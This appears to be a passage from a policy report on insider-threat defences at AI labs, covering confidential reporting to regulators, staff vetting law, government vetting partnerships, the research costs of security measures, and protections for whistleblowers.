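Labs have good reason not to publish details of their insider defences, since a disloyal employee would read them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) therefore proposes that labs send regulators a confidential report covering how many people have each kind of access to the lab's internal models, how the lab vets staff for high-risk jobs, how many people it flagged in the period, and any security breaches and how it responded. Labs would also report how many people can use versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters.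 A disloyal employee could misuse these versions without stealing anything.

Some of the legal basis exists. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing the risks of using those models internally, and to report on the risks regularly. Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific and commits its signatories to protecting against insider threats. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

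Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of reports depends on how well the regulator can judge them. A regulator would need staff who know how many flagged employees is normal. It would also hold a description of every leading lab's weak points in one place, which foreign spies would want at least as much as any single lab's secrets. If labs submitted counts and test results, without names or the layout of their defences, a leak would do less harm.

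### California's law on investigative reports

California's rules on outside investigations of applicants, described earlier, come from its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The act covers reports that an employer buys about a person's character and way of life, and a person can claim at least $10,000 from a company that violates their rights under it.

The law makes an exception when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. A lab with evidence that an engineer has been copying files could therefore hire investigators without warning him. It could not do the same for every applicant for a job with access to weights. Those applicants could ask for copies of their reports, and a foreign spy agency might learn from a report what the investigators know.

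Just Security suggests that Congress could override such rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. But these rules protect people against errors. An investigator can confuse two people with the same name, and an applicant who never sees the report cannot point out the mistake. A compromise would be to show applicants the facts about themselves, such as debts, jobs and addresses, and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

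The SL5 draft lists as unresolved whether the monitoring it proposes after hiring is feasible in California, where employees have rights over their personal data, and in Illinois, which restricts the use of fingerprints and face scans. It also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens and staff in foreign offices, which is a large gap for labs that employ so many foreign researchers.

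### What the government has offered

American law limits what officials may tell employers from government files. INSA (2020), an association of people and companies working in American intelligence, asked for changes to those limits so that contractors could learn which of their staff posed a risk. Without such changes, an agency might know that an engineer had met a foreign intelligence officer, and his employer might promote him without knowing about the meeting.

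The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in October. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, and staged attacks on a lab's defences. This wording made each kind of help optional, so officials could have met the deadline without vetting anyone.

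The government could help labs vet staff in several ways. A lab with a classified contract can sponsor employees for ordinary clearances, but only those who need classified information for their work. An agency could instead check a name against its intelligence files and return a recommendation without granting a clearance. Gekker and colleagues describe this kind of partial check as an option for staff in sensitive jobs. It would suit a lab better because it could cover foreign researchers and would leave hiring decisions to the lab. Agencies might need new powers from Congress to vet large numbers of people who handle no government secrets.

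### How experts ranked vetting

Gekker and colleagues rank government-supported background checks tenth in a list of the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Vetting does not appear in their separate list of the most important measures, which includes permissions for AI agents, hardware that protects weights in use and tamper-proof storage for weights.

To produce the rankings, 14 people at a workshop rated the importance of each idea, and seven others estimated the effort it would take. The researchers then counted how many projects were already under way. An idea scored well on cost-effectiveness if it was important, fairly easy and neglected. "Cost" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money.

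The ranking summarises the opinions of 14 well-informed people. Nobody measured how many thefts vetting prevents, and a different 14 people might easily have ranked it fifteenth instead of tenth. Some of the researchers disclose that they also work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI labs. Irregular does not sell vetting, so this interest is unlikely to have raised vetting's rank.

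### The cost to research

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that security can slow research and put off talented people. They also warn of "single points of failure". If only two people may approve a transfer and one of them is ill, work stops.

The SL5 draft might hinder safety researchers more than any others. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, needs direct access to the weights, so it has to happen in an enclave. Researchers in this field often try something, look at the result and immediately try something else. If a colleague first had to test and sign every change, an afternoon's exploration could take weeks.

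The draft eases this by allowing faster, less tightly controlled work elsewhere on the SL5 network. Interpretability researchers could develop a method on a smaller model there and take only the finished version into the enclave. This would work for many questions, but not for those about behaviour that appears only in the largest models. Labs could also approve a set of tools flexible enough for most exploration, so that researchers rarely needed new code signed. Nobody has published a measurement of the delay, and the mock data centres are a good opportunity to make one.

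Closer monitoring may also make loyal staff feel distrusted. The tiers help because a lab can explain to the 40 people who handle weights why their jobs are different, and can pay them more to compensate. The lab should also monitor senior executives with the same access, because employees will reasonably resent rules that exempt the people who wrote them.

### Whistleblowers and government influence

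A system for catching leakers can also catch people who report misconduct. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said OpenAI had given him a formal warning after he shared a memo with board members criticising the company's defences against foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a lab with more monitoring would have more material it could use to dismiss a critic on security grounds.

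Employees who report risks have only partial legal protection. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks and has required large developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who noticed the same problem might not qualify. Federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but many practices that worry AI researchers are legal.

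A lab could bar its insider-threat team from reading employees' messages to regulators, lawyers and the anonymous reporting channel, and require someone outside management to approve any investigation of an employee who has recently raised a concern. Spies might file complaints to gain protection, but the outside reviewer could still approve an investigation if the evidence were good. These rules would also help security, since the employees who complained about OpenAI's wide access to code were trying to make the company more secure.

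Government vetting raises a similar worry on a larger scale. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withheld the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later opposed a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the Energy Department cancelled that decision, calling the process flawed. If officials could decide who works on the most capable models, they could use that power against a researcher who criticised the military's use of AI.

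The June memorandum gives some grounds for concern because, although it offers companies help, it also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without government approval, to disable or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that another new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details remain confidential.

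Labs could accept the help on the conditions that the agency gives a recommendation with at least a summary of its reasons, the lab makes the decision, and the employee can appeal to somebody independent of both. Vetting only the few people with direct access to weights would also limit how many careers the government could affect. These conditions would be hard to uphold in practice, since a lab that kept an employee against official advice would be taking a risk with a government that, in June 2026, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order.
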